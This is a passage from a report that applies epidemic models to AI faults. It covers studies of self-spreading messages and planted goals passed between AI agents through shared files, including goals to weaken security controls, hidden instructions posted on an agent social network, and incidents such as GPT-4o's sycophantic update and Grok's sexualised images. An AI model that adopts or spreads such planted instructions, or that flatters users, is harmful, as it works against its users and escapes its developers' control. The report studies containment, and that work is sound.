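*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tracked messages between AI agents over many hand-offs. The agents met in pairs. After each meeting, the researchers wiped the agents' conversations and checked whether each agent's files would lead it to spread the message at its next meeting. Agents that had saved the message among the standing instructions they load at every start infected 55% of the agents they met. Those that had saved it elsewhere infected 17%, mostly because they never brought it up again. An outbreak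 grows when an infected agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of infection per meeting, so the first kind of agent needs to meet at least two others and the second kind at least six.

The success rate stayed fairly constant from one meeting to the next, but the content sometimes changed. After several retellings, a message about American dominance turned into remarks about the type of computer the agents were running on, and it kept spreading just as well. An agent with the altered message carries something contagious that no longer does the original harm, so whether it still counts as a case depends on the case definition. Harmful messages spread less readily than harmless ones.

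#### R in a simulated office

The most detailed measurements come from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026), a study with contributors from the University of Cambridge and the CISPA security research centre in Germany. The researchers simulated workplaces and social circles in which everyone had an AI assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not message each other and only read and wrote files for their users, who shared the files. Each simulation began with one or more files containing a planted goal, which ranged from preferring a certain soft drink to weakening a security control. An assistant counted as a case once it adopted the goal.

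In 36 small simulations of three to 12 assistants, a single file infected 38% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With only security-related goals, the shares were 27% and 91%. The researchers then ran each of four models in three larger simulations with 30 assistants, three planted files and up to 60 time steps.

| Model | Assistants infected | Early R | Dispersion k | Median generation interval |
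| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60% to 80% | 1.32 | above 1,000 | 9 steps |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77% to 97% | 2.12 | 0.37 | 10 steps |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90% to 100% | 1.57 | 1.18 | 10 steps |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90% to 100% | 1.59 | 0.62 | 10 steps |

"Early" refers to assistants infected in the first 15 steps. Their R across all four models was 1.66, close to the values for Ebola in Guinea and Liberia. R later fell below 1 for every model as the simulations ran out of uninfected assistants. Two of the models showed superspreading like that seen with COVID-19. Among all infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the infections. With GPT-5.6 Luna, no assistant infected more than three others, which is why its k is so large.

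These numbers show that R can be measured for agents, but they are a poor guide to its value outside the simulation. Each model's early R is based on only 19 to 30 infected assistants. With Kimi-K2.6, one assistant infected 19 others, and without that assistant the early R would be about 1.4 instead of 2.12.

The schedule of tasks matters even more. The formula for dying out by chance gives three infected agents roughly a 26% chance of starting no lasting outbreak, with an R of 1.66 and a k of 0.79 (the value for all four models together). About three of the 12 larger simulations should therefore have died out. None did, because the researchers had arranged who read which file, and when, so that outbreaks would not die out. That makes sense for studying how an outbreak develops, but it means we cannot use the simulations to estimate how often one would start.

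The attack was also unusually strong. The researchers tuned it separately for each model, which took between 109 and 4,002 trial runs, and it had outside help in spreading. An accidental fault would have neither advantage. When the researchers tested a version without outside help on a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one file turned 21% of assistants into carriers able to pass the goal on, compared with 32% to 73% in the main experiments.

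The generation interval is measured in simulated steps, which have no fixed length in real time. Each assistant received a task about once every nine or ten steps, so an interval of ten steps means that an infected assistant typically infected the next one about a turn later. Spread could be very fast in an office where assistants handle shared files every few minutes, but much slower where they do so once a week, which would give the developer more time to respond than health workers often have in an outbreak.

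The number of cases rose roughly in a straight line, by about one assistant every two steps, because assistants did not come across infected files often enough for faster growth. The daily doubling in the earlier table is therefore closer to a worst case than to anything in these simulations.

#### Resets and quarantine

The researchers found no measurable forgetting in infected assistants for up to 15 steps after infection, so recovery would have to come from outside, for example from someone clearing the assistant's memory. In a simple model, halving how long each assistant can infect others would halve R, from 1.66 to 0.83, and end the outbreak.

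But the assistants' files stay infectious. In one simulation, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 steps. Including the infections those assistants passed on, it accounted for 22 of the 30 cases. Like the Broad Street pump, the file was a shared source of infection, but an infected assistant had created it. In another simulation, one chain of infections paused for 23 steps and then resumed. The researchers conclude that resetting an assistant's memory would not end an outbreak, because the next infected file could infect it again. This is plausible, but they tested neither resetting nor quarantine. Wu and colleagues recommend both measures but did not test them either. A useful experiment would compare only resetting the assistants with resetting them and removing the infected files at the same time.

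Assumptions about recovery can greatly change R. *AgentWorm* (2026) calculates an R of 21 to 32 by assuming that, in each cycle, every agent has five contacts and operators clean up 5% of infected agents. If they cleaned up half, the same formula would give an R of about 1.6 to 2.4. Neither clean-up rate was measured, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how contagious agents are.

#### When agents do not infect one another one at a time

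The reproduction number R works best if one contact is enough to infect an agent and if infected agents do the harm. Markets violate the second condition. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes how agents that work correctly can amplify what a compromised agent has written into a shared environment. If the compromised agent posts false news and others sell, the price falls, which may lead still more agents to sell. Isolating infected agents would remove only the one that posted the news, because the others are working correctly and the harm spreads through the price.

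The first condition can also fail because agents may change their behaviour only after several others have done so. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that had all settled on the same one of two words. The agents followed rules that earlier researchers had extracted from four older language models. A committed group then always used the other word. On the network with the most unequal connections, the group needed a median of 3% of all agents to tip the population if its members had the most connections, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest connections.

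This is a case-count threshold in quite a strong sense, because a group well above the critical size usually converts everyone else and a group well below it usually fails to. The threshold doesn't come from limited capacity or from a value of R. Anyone who estimated R by watching a single deviant agent would conclude that nothing could spread. Choosing between two words is very different from adopting a harmful plan, but if agents do adopt plans by following the majority, there would be an early window for containment, and its size would depend on where in the network the first cases are.

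An epidemic curve can fit data well even if a different mechanism produced the data. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted an infection model to the spread of a planted codeword among five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each network layout. The model reproduced the observed curves, but with so few agents and rounds, other models whose curves rise and level off would probably have fitted too.

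### Model outputs that enter training data

Models learn from text on the internet, and other models write a growing share of it. If a model trains mostly on such text, its output becomes less accurate and less varied, which researchers call *model collapse*. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, describes this as an epidemic in two populations, text collections and models. Contaminated collections infect the models that train on them, and those models produce text that contaminates more collections. Filtering a collection or retraining a model removes the infection, but the collection or model can be infected again.

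Wang derives this formula:

R0 = √( βD × βM / ((γD + μD) × (γM + μM)) ).

The β's are the monthly rates at which models contaminate text collections (D, for data) and collections contaminate models (M). The γ's are the monthly rates of cleaning, and the μ's are the rates at which old collections and models go out of use. In the baseline scenario this gives

√( 0.216 × 0.340 / (0.119 × 0.090) ) = 2.62.

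Contamination spreads from one model to another in two steps, from model to text and then from text to model. R0 describes only one step, which is why it is calculated with a square root. Over both steps, one contaminated model leads to 2.62², or about seven, further contaminated models.

R0 is 1.10 in an optimistic scenario and 6.63 in a pessimistic one. Wang warns that all these numbers are "conditional scenario outputs, not ecosystem measurements", and the inputs are indeed rough. The estimate for the growth of machine-written text is based on six data points. The cleaning rate for text collections, about 10% a month, is roughly the product of a detector's success rate (85%) and a guess at the share of platforms that use one (12%). R0 was above 1 in 98.2% of the input combinations Wang sampled, but that percentage depends on the ranges Wang chose and is not the probability that an epidemic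 is under way. Still, if the baseline were right, bringing R0 down to 1 through better filtering alone would be hard, because the monthly cleaning rate would have to rise from 10% to about 80%.

Wang also ran experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each generation trained on text from the one before, with or without real text mixed in. Wang measured how badly each model predicted real text, using a score called perplexity, where lower is better. After seven rounds without any real text, perplexity had risen from 33.5 to 126.9. When half the text was real, it rose only to 35.9. The damage depended on the share of machine-written text, and classing models only as infected or healthy leaves out these differences in degree. A model trained on 50% machine-written text would count as infected with a cut-off of 40% and as healthy with a cut-off of 60%, although its small loss of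 quality would be the same.

This route matters less for containing one faulty model than an R0 of 2.62 suggests. Wang's model concerns a general decline in quality, to which thousands of models contribute. A specific fault, such as overlooking decimal commas, would have to appear in published text, get past the filters and be frequent enough to influence a later model that also trains on millions of correct examples. In most cases the later model would probably not learn it. Measuring R for such a fault would require access to the training data of all later models, to count those that learned it from the first one's output. Each generation would also take as long as it takes to publish text, collect it and train a new model, so detection delays of a few days would hardly matter.

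### Users who copy a misuse method

A person who discovers how to get forbidden output from a model may tell others, who may pass it on. Here each case is a person, and R is the average number of people who successfully use the method after learning it from each case. None of the studies of agents and training data covers this route.

A developer with records of how people use its hosted model could estimate R from the growth in recognizable attempts. If the number of new users of the method doubles every d days and the generation interval is always T days, then

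R = 2^(T/d).

Suppose the number doubles every three days. R is then 1.26 if people typically pass the method on one day after learning it, 2 if they wait three days, and 4 if they wait six. The records show the doubling time but usually not this delay (the generation interval), because they do not show who learned from whom. The developer also sees only attempts on its own model, and only those it recognizes.

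Even the doubling may not mean that harm is spreading from case to case. If someone posts the method on a popular website, thousands of people can learn it from that page rather than from each other. That is a common-source outbreak, and it would end if the site removed the page and nobody had copied it. If readers repost the method elsewhere, every copy becomes a new source, and removing them one by one runs into the same capacity limits as contact tracing.

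However, if the developer of a hosted model can block the method itself, it stops every use at once without having to find the users or the pages. R then falls to nearly zero, at least until someone finds a variant. With open weights, people can keep using an old copy on which the method still works.

### Do real agents behave like the simulated ones?

Of the three routes, agents offer the best case for an epidemic model. Experiments have shown that harmful content can pass through a long series of agents, that several models are susceptible and that R can exceed 1. Tests of single agents on ordinary tasks would miss this danger. Some of the conditions for such spread have also appeared outside these experiments. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a report by OpenAI that self-copying instructions emerged while the company was training its models against attacks, although they affected only simulated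 tools. It also cites a count of 506 posts with hidden instructions for AI readers within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI agents.

Agents on Moltbook seem to influence each other very little, though, so an attempt there may not lead to an outbreak. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied the network when it had about 2.6 million registered agents. They compared the meaning of agents' posts over time and found that commenting on other agents' posts had no measurable effect on what an agent wrote afterwards. This is the strongest evidence against the epidemic model, because it comes from a large network that wasn't built to produce an outbreak. If agents ignore what they read, p is close to zero, and no realistic number of readers will lift R above 1.

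Papadopoulos and colleagues reached a similar result by another method. When they sent their messages through posts on a local copy of Moltbook instead of direct conversations, the same procedure no longer produced a message that spread. The agents were more suspicious of posts, and other posts diluted the message. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts at self-spreading messages but no evidence that any had been very successful.

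*MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 Moltbook agents over one month, did find that hostile posts early in a thread made later replies more hostile. The agents rarely escalated these conflicts and tended to withdraw. That looks like contagion with an R below 1, though the researchers did not calculate it. Li and colleagues' method could also miss a rare infection. Measuring shifts in the average topic of an agent's posts is a sensitive test for general influence, but an instruction that one reader in a thousand adopts would hardly show up. On a forum with several thousand readers per post, that adoption rate would be enough for an outbreak.

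Moltbook also differs from the places where an outbreak would do most damage. An assistant has much more reason to act on a report from its user's colleague than on a stranger's post. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents were less susceptible when they believed they were on a social network. But agents with a job to do often got distracted and didn't pass the message on, which would slow an outbreak in a workplace. Field data on assistants that exchange files within a company would be far more informative than data from Moltbook or a simulation.

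The simulated networks of *Share-Borne AI Virus* were also unusually uniform, with every assistant in a simulation running on the same model. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, susceptibility varied greatly between models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the messages at all. Suppose a message infects half the agents that run on one model and none of the others, and that 30% of all agents run on that model. The average p is then 0.15, and an infected agent has to meet seven others before the outbreak grows, instead of the three it would have to meet if every agent ran on that model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points out that where all agents run on the same model, there is no such variation to slow the spread.

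Most of this evidence concerns deliberate attacks, but a developer deciding on a rollback is often dealing with an ordinary error. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) raises the question of under what conditions a network of agents can be reliable and still keep the spread of ordinary errors below the epidemic threshold. The two aims can conflict because the connections that let agents correct each other's mistakes also let them pass mistakes on.

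Harm from a faulty model also differs from disease in what spreads. If version 2 of a model has a fault, every agent running version 2 has it from the start, so none can catch it from another. Agents instead pass each other text, such as an instruction, a false belief or an unsafe plan, and the fault makes them susceptible to that text. Rolling back to a less susceptible version would therefore be more like vaccinating a whole population overnight than isolating the sick.

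Such a vaccination might not require a new model. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning about self-spreading messages to agents' instructions, and infections practically stopped. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop messages to overcome it, and in many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to delete the message. At an R of 1.66, protecting a little over 40% of agents at random would be enough to bring R below 1. The developer of a hosted model could add such a warning for every agent at once, however many were already infected. For agents that run on open weights, each operator would have to add it separately, so containment could still depend on the number of cases.

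## How do developers withdraw a model, and how fast does it work?

Developers' options for dealing with a faulty model range from adding a warning to its instructions, which is about the mildest, to shutting it down, which is the most drastic. O'Brien and colleagues wrote their framework in 2023, when there was very little public work on what to do about a model after its release. They sorted the options for a hosted model into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on what it can do, limits on what people may use it for, and shutdown. Developers have since tried most of these, sometimes several in one week. The dates some developers have published suggest that the technical work is often quick, and that much of the delay comes from noticing the fault and deciding to act.

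### The measures, from mildest to strongest

A *system prompt* is text that the developer puts in front of every conversation, usually hidden from users. A product engineer can change it without retraining the model, and the change soon reaches all of the product's users. The same is true of a filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. The developer should have tests ready, because a new instruction can itself cause harm. In April 2026 Anthropic instructed the model in Claude Code, its programming agent, to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader test then showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction four days after adding it.

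A new prompt or filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the fault can reappear when somebody words a request in an unexpected way. Businesses that connect through the API often write their own system prompts, and a change to the prompt in the developer's chat app doesn't reach them.

Disabling one tool, such as web browsing or photo editing, helps only if the fault depends on that tool. The developer must have built the tool so that engineers can switch it off separately, and must know every product that offers it. Everything else keeps working, so the measure causes little disruption, but a fault in the model itself may then show up through another tool. O'Brien and colleagues also list limits on autonomy, which might let an agent answer questions but not carry out tasks.

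Staff who deal with abuse are usually responsible for limiting or banning accounts. They need records that link a harmful use to an account, which are difficult to get when people reach the model through another company's product. The developer may then see only that company's account, and has to ask for its help or cut off all its customers. Banning is also the one measure here that takes more work as cases increase, much like contact tracing. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per account, 50 accounts take about one working day and 5,000 take about 100. Software can do it faster but bans more innocent people. Bans don't help when a fault appears in ordinary use, because no user is to blame.

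For a rollback, engineers need a stored earlier version without the fault, and it still has to work with the software that others have built around the model since. They also need spare computers, because they can't stop the whole service while the servers load a different model. Suppose the spare machines amount to a share s of those in use. Engineers load the old version onto the spare machines, move that share of the traffic there, and then do the same with the machines they have just freed. This takes 1/s rounds. If each round takes t hours,

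time for a rollback = t/s.

If each round takes one hour, the rollback takes 20 hours when s is 5% and four hours when s is 25%, regardless of how many people the fault has harmed. A rollback also removes the new version's improvements, which may include fixes for other faults.

Revoking access for a group requires knowing who belongs to it. O'Brien and colleagues mention that OpenAI blocked users in Italy, and the order that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 concerned foreign nationals. A developer can also keep an *allowlist* of approved customers, such as hospitals or emergency services, who stay connected when everyone else loses access. These customers keep using the faulty model, and their accounts become more attractive to attackers. In the scenario where users of a leaked rival model bypass a company's filters, the company considers keeping its approved customers connected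 but decides against it because attackers could break into their accounts.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish several kinds of shutdown: taking a model off the market, cutting the power to the machines that run it, destroying the model and its data, and forbidding its return until an independent reviewer approves. Senior managers will normally decide whether to shut a model down, because the company loses revenue and its customers' products may stop working. Those customers need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Even destroying the developer's copy doesn't affect copies elsewhere or what the model has already produced.

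### Response plans before and after the first incidents

O'Brien and colleagues divide the response to an incident into preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up, a scheme they borrowed from computer security. During preparation, the developer tries to settle disputes in advance by writing down which events should trigger which measures and who decides, and by reserving the right in its contracts to restrict the model. In one of their examples, the trigger is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model available only to safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it solves the problem.

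They wanted software to make some of these decisions, because a filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen has to act before people could meet to decide. For other decisions, they cited Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. They did not recommend how a company should divide this authority among its staff.

Large developers were slow to publish plans for handling incidents after a model's release. A December 2024 article in Tech Policy Press argued that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked clear and detailed plans of this kind. Anthropic's policy promised internal procedures, including for severe safeguard failures, but gave no details.

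Microsoft has since published a procedure with target times, which the 2023 framework lacked. Its responders try to reduce ongoing harm within the first hour by blocking known bad inputs, adding filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours they look for related problems and extend the measures, mostly with software because there may be thousands of items to check. They repair the model or its filters last, which may take longer. They look for the cause throughout, without delaying these steps.

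Adding a filter before a rollback is complete can prevent many cases. Suppose a fault causes 500 cases a day, and a rollback takes 24 hours and has no effect until it is complete. Without a filter, there will be 500 more cases during the rollback. If a filter stops 80% of them after the first hour, there will be about 117, with 21 in the first hour and 96 in the other 23.

Microsoft warns that lists of forbidden inputs are useful only in an emergency, because attackers find new wordings. Repairs are also harder to test than in ordinary software, because the same prompt may produce a harmful answer one day and a harmless one the next. A single successful test is therefore weak evidence that the repair works, and Microsoft recommends a period of close monitoring after each stage.

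OpenAI and Anthropic have also changed their procedures after faults of their own. They mostly promised better tests before release and closer monitoring afterwards. Anthropic also promised new debugging tools that should shorten repairs, but neither company set a maximum time for withdrawing a faulty version.

### GPT-4o and the flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and the company went ahead. OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day.

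By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday they began a rollback to the previous version. The rollback took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. OpenAI therefore took about three days to recognise the fault and two to remove it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Fewer must have encountered the faulty version, since not everyone will have used GPT-4o during those five days.

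### Three failures of Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on his social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed Grok's prompt without authorisation. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, such as a baseball player's statistics. This went on for a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI reversed the change and announced that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports.

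Two months later an update accidentally brought back old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post that Grok was answering. Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. According to xAI's timeline in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update went live at about 11 p.m. on July 7. Staff noticed the replies the next morning and disabled the chatbot on X after the update had been live for 16 hours, which would be about 3 p.m. They identified the lines responsible by experimenting with the instructions.

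The response to Grok's image editing was much slower. On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature for altering photos, and people used it to undress women and children in pictures. Use rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared an image of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 4.4 million images that Grok posted on X from December 31 until January 8, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the number at just over three million, using a broader definition that included men and children.

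*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by January 3 Grok's account had posted that there were "lapses in safeguards" and that a fix was urgent. X restricted the feature to paying users on January 8. On January 14 it announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. Grok then mostly refused requests for bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The limits also did not cover Grok's own app and website. In early February, Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported that the chatbot still made sexualized images even after reporters told it that the people shown had not consented.

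Technical difficulty can hardly explain why xAI took five days after the post about lapses to impose the first restriction, since in July it had switched off all of Grok's replies on X within a day. At the average rate for the period, Grok posted about 2.4 million images in those five days, including roughly a million sexualised images of women. The post is weak evidence of when managers understood the problem, because Grok itself writes posts on that account. However, newspapers were already reporting the complaints by then.

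### Bugs in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. One of them, a routing error that began on August 5, sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error worse on August 29, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

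Another bug, introduced on August 25, put stray characters into answers, such as Thai in a reply to an English question. A third, introduced at about the same time, sometimes made the software miss the most probable next word. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and did not investigate until late in the month.

Engineers removed the cause of the stray characters on September 2. They rolled back the code that caused the overlooked words for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and, after further complaints, for Opus 3 on September 12. They also rolled it back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they could not reproduce the bug there. The fix for the routing error took longest to spread. Anthropic deployed it on September 4, but it did not reach all of the company's own platforms and Google's cloud service until September 16.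 Anthropic closed the incident in its log, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 17, while the fix was still being rolled out to Amazon's cloud service.

In spring 2026 Anthropic again had to reverse several changes, this time in Claude Code and related products. On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning because long pauses had made the program look frozen. Users soon complained that the program seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried notices and a more visible setting, but most people left the default alone, and it restored the old one on April 7. A bug introduced on March 26 made the model lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic took over a week to find the bug and fixed it on April 10. Like the 25-word limit, these faults were in the product, not the model, so they didn't affect customers who used the API directly.

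### Waymo's pauses and recalls

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The agency calls the remedy a recall even when Waymo only sends new software to cars it owns and operates. In this report's terms, most of these recalls are changes to a hosted system.

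On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). All affected cars received new maps and stricter weather limits by the end of that day, though Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy (NHTSA, 2026).

Its trouble with freeways lasted much longer. In six incidents in Phoenix on April 11 and 19, cars drove past closure signs into construction zones, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that Waymo's safety committee began to review them on April 20. The committee restricted freeway driving in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars drove into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the next day the company suspended freeway driving everywhere, according to American Bazaar (2026). A restriction in Phoenix alone could not contain the fault,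 because cars in other cities already had similar software. (The causes were not quite the same, since some cars in the Bay Area may have entered the closed lanes to avoid other hazards.)

Waymo resumed freeway rides on July 29 (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Its cars then entered closed lanes again, eight times between October 1 and November 6 and three times on November 9, according to Rivers (2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 11 California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide the same day (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

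Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned how the cars respond to police officers directing traffic, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had completed the update for this problem on November 6. The other concerned closed freeway lanes and had no fix at the end of November.

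An installed fix may also fail. Waymo's software release of August 20, 2025, had a fault that let cars pass stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists an incident on September 22 and a corrected release on November 5. Waymo told NHTSA that all cars had the correction by November 17. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after November 17.

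### How long the withdrawals took

In the table, "full effect" is the date on which the developer finished putting the measure in place, whether or not it worked.

| Fault | Live from | Recognised | Decision to act | Full effect | Exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, flattery | April 24–25, 2025 | April 27 | April 27 (prompt), April 28 (rollback) | About April 29 | Some of 500 million weekly users |
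| Grok, "white genocide" | May 14, 2025 | Not known | Not known | Within hours | Not known |
| Grok, antisemitic replies | July 7, 2025, 11 p.m. | July 8, morning | July 8 | July 8, about 3 p.m. | Not known |
| Claude, routing error | August 5, 2025 | Late August | By September 4 | September 16; later on Amazon's cloud | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| Waymo, school buses | August 20, 2025 | After September 22 | By November 5 | November 17 | 2,895 cars in the later inquiry |
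| Claude, stray characters | August 25, 2025 | By September 2 | By September 2 | September 2 | Not known |
| Claude, overlooked words | August 25–26, 2025 | By September 4 | By September 4 | September 12 | Not known |
| Grok, sexualised images | December 29, 2025 | By January 3, 2026 | January 8 | Incomplete in February | At least 1.8 million images of women |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | March 4, 2026 | Complaints soon after | By April 7 | April 7 | Not known |
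| Claude Code, lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | By April 10 | By April 10 | April 10 | Not known |
| Claude Code, 25-word limit | April 16, 2026 | By April 20 | By April 20 | April 20 | Not known |
| Waymo, flooded roads | Before April 20, 2026 | April 20 | April 20 | April 20 (limits only) | Not known |
| Waymo, construction zones | By April 11, 2026 | April 20 | After April 20 (Phoenix), May 19 (everywhere) | May 19 (pause only) | Nearly 4,000 cars |
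| Waymo, closed lanes | By autumn 2026 | By November 11 | November 11 | November 11 (pause only) | 4,488 cars |

The total time ranges from a few hours to about three months. The fastest withdrawals followed faults that anybody could see, such as a chatbot praising Hitler in public. The routing error, which at first affected fewer than one request in a hundred, took six weeks to remove even from Anthropic's own platforms. More than half of that time passed before the company knew what it was looking for.

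But developers did not always act once they recognized a problem. Anthropic knew of the complaints about Claude Code's reasoning setting for weeks and hoped that milder measures would be enough. In the chatbot cases where the times of recognition and first action are both known, developers took some hours at best to act, so they did not clearly meet Microsoft's one-hour target.

These cases are not a representative sample. Companies have most reason to publish an account of a fault when users have already noticed it, so the record probably omits faults that staff caught within minutes, as well as faults that nobody has noticed yet. The dates when faults were recognized also come mainly from the companies, which may prefer a later date because it makes their response look faster.

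### Why more cases hardly mean more work

Apart from bans, most measures against a fault in a hosted model have no case-count threshold, because they act on something all users share, such as a prompt, a routing rule or a set of weights. Anthropic's fix for the routing error was the same code whether the error affected 0.8% of requests or 16%. Waymo could take all its cars off the freeways the day California banned them, because it did not have to visit each car or persuade an owner.

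Withdrawing a model takes more work when it runs in more separate places. Anthropic offers Claude through its own services, Amazon's and Google's, on three kinds of chips, and the bugs showed different symptoms on different platforms. A change that is quick on one platform may need separate testing on each of the others. Where a cloud partner holds a copy of the weights, the developer may also need the partner's staff to act. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to agree on tools and procedures with partners in advance. Without such an agreement, the fault remains until the slowest partner has acted. A company can have the same difficulty with its own products. xAI, for example, restricted Grok's image feature on X but left it available elsewhere.

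A model is also harder to withdraw when other products depend on it. If a clinic's software can't work without the model, someone has to arrange a substitute, and the developer may hesitate to act until that is done. This work increases with the number of dependent customers, even if the fault has harmed only one of them. Suppose 40 hospitals each need a week to switch to another system, and the developer can support ten at a time. A complete shutdown then takes four weeks, unless the developer is willing to leave some hospitals without a substitute. Keeping hospitals connected while they wait avoids an outage but exposes patients to the fault, so the customers with the strongest case for keeping access may be those for whom a wrong answer is most dangerous.

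A rollback can also fail because the earlier version is unsafe too, and this can be hard to judge, as one of the Claude bugs shows. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had removed the cause and deleted the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. The old version was therefore a good one to return to, but only because it included a workaround whose full effect nobody had understood.

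When no safe version exists, the developer can still stop the use that causes harm, as Waymo did when it paused freeway driving. This is easy when the harmful use is clearly separate from the rest. Waymo's cars can drive on city streets without using freeways, but a chatbot that flatters people may do so in a conversation about anything. A restriction also works only while it is in force. Waymo's first nationwide freeway pause lasted ten weeks, and about three months after it ended, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a single day.

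## Are faults noticed early enough to act?

A developer that decides to withdraw a hosted model can often do it in a day or two, so the harm a fault does depends largely on how long it goes unnoticed. Premise 4 of the argument for an early window is that the people responsible can recognise a fault while cases are still few. Whether they can depends on how much harm the fault does before anyone can detect it, not just on how long detection takes. A fault that harms one person a month can go unnoticed for a year and still be small, while one that agents pass on every few minutes may be out of control within an afternoon.

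### Harm before the first symptom

Faults in models, like SARS and COVID-19, differ in how much happens before the first visible sign. Grok's praise of Hitler was obvious immediately, but if a model misreads a decimal comma, a patient may take ten times the right dose for weeks before anyone connects the illness with the software.

Suppose such a fault causes 500 cases a day and its effects take 30 days to show. It will cause 15,000 cases before the developer can receive a complaint, however well the developer handles complaints. The developer can find the fault sooner only by looking for the error itself, for example by checking a sample of doses against the original notes.

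For a fault that agents pass to one another, isolation works only if θ, the share of spread that happens before a case is recognisable, is below 1/R. In the simulated office, where R was 1.66, the limit is 60%. The experiment did not measure θ, but its timing suggests that keeping θ below this limit would be hard. An infected assistant typically infected the next one about one task later, so a monitor would have to recognise most infected assistants from their first task after infection.

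### The arithmetic of staged release

Suppose that people report one harmful case in 100. On average, about 100 cases then occur before the first report, whether the fault causes 500 cases a day or five. More generally, if r is the share of cases that people report and the developer acts on the first report,

total cases = 1/r + cases per day × reaction delay.

For a fault that would cause 500 cases a day at full release, with a reaction delay of one day, the formula gives these averages at different stages of a release:

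| Share of users with the new version | Cases per day | Wait for the first report | Cases before the first report | Cases during the reaction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5 | 20 days | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| 10% | 50 | 2 days | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 100% | 500 | 5 hours | 100 | 500 | 600 |

A 1% release cuts the harm done during the response a hundredfold, but it delays the first report from five hours to 20 days and does not prevent the first 100 cases. A 10% release achieves most of that reduction, and the first report arrives after only two days.

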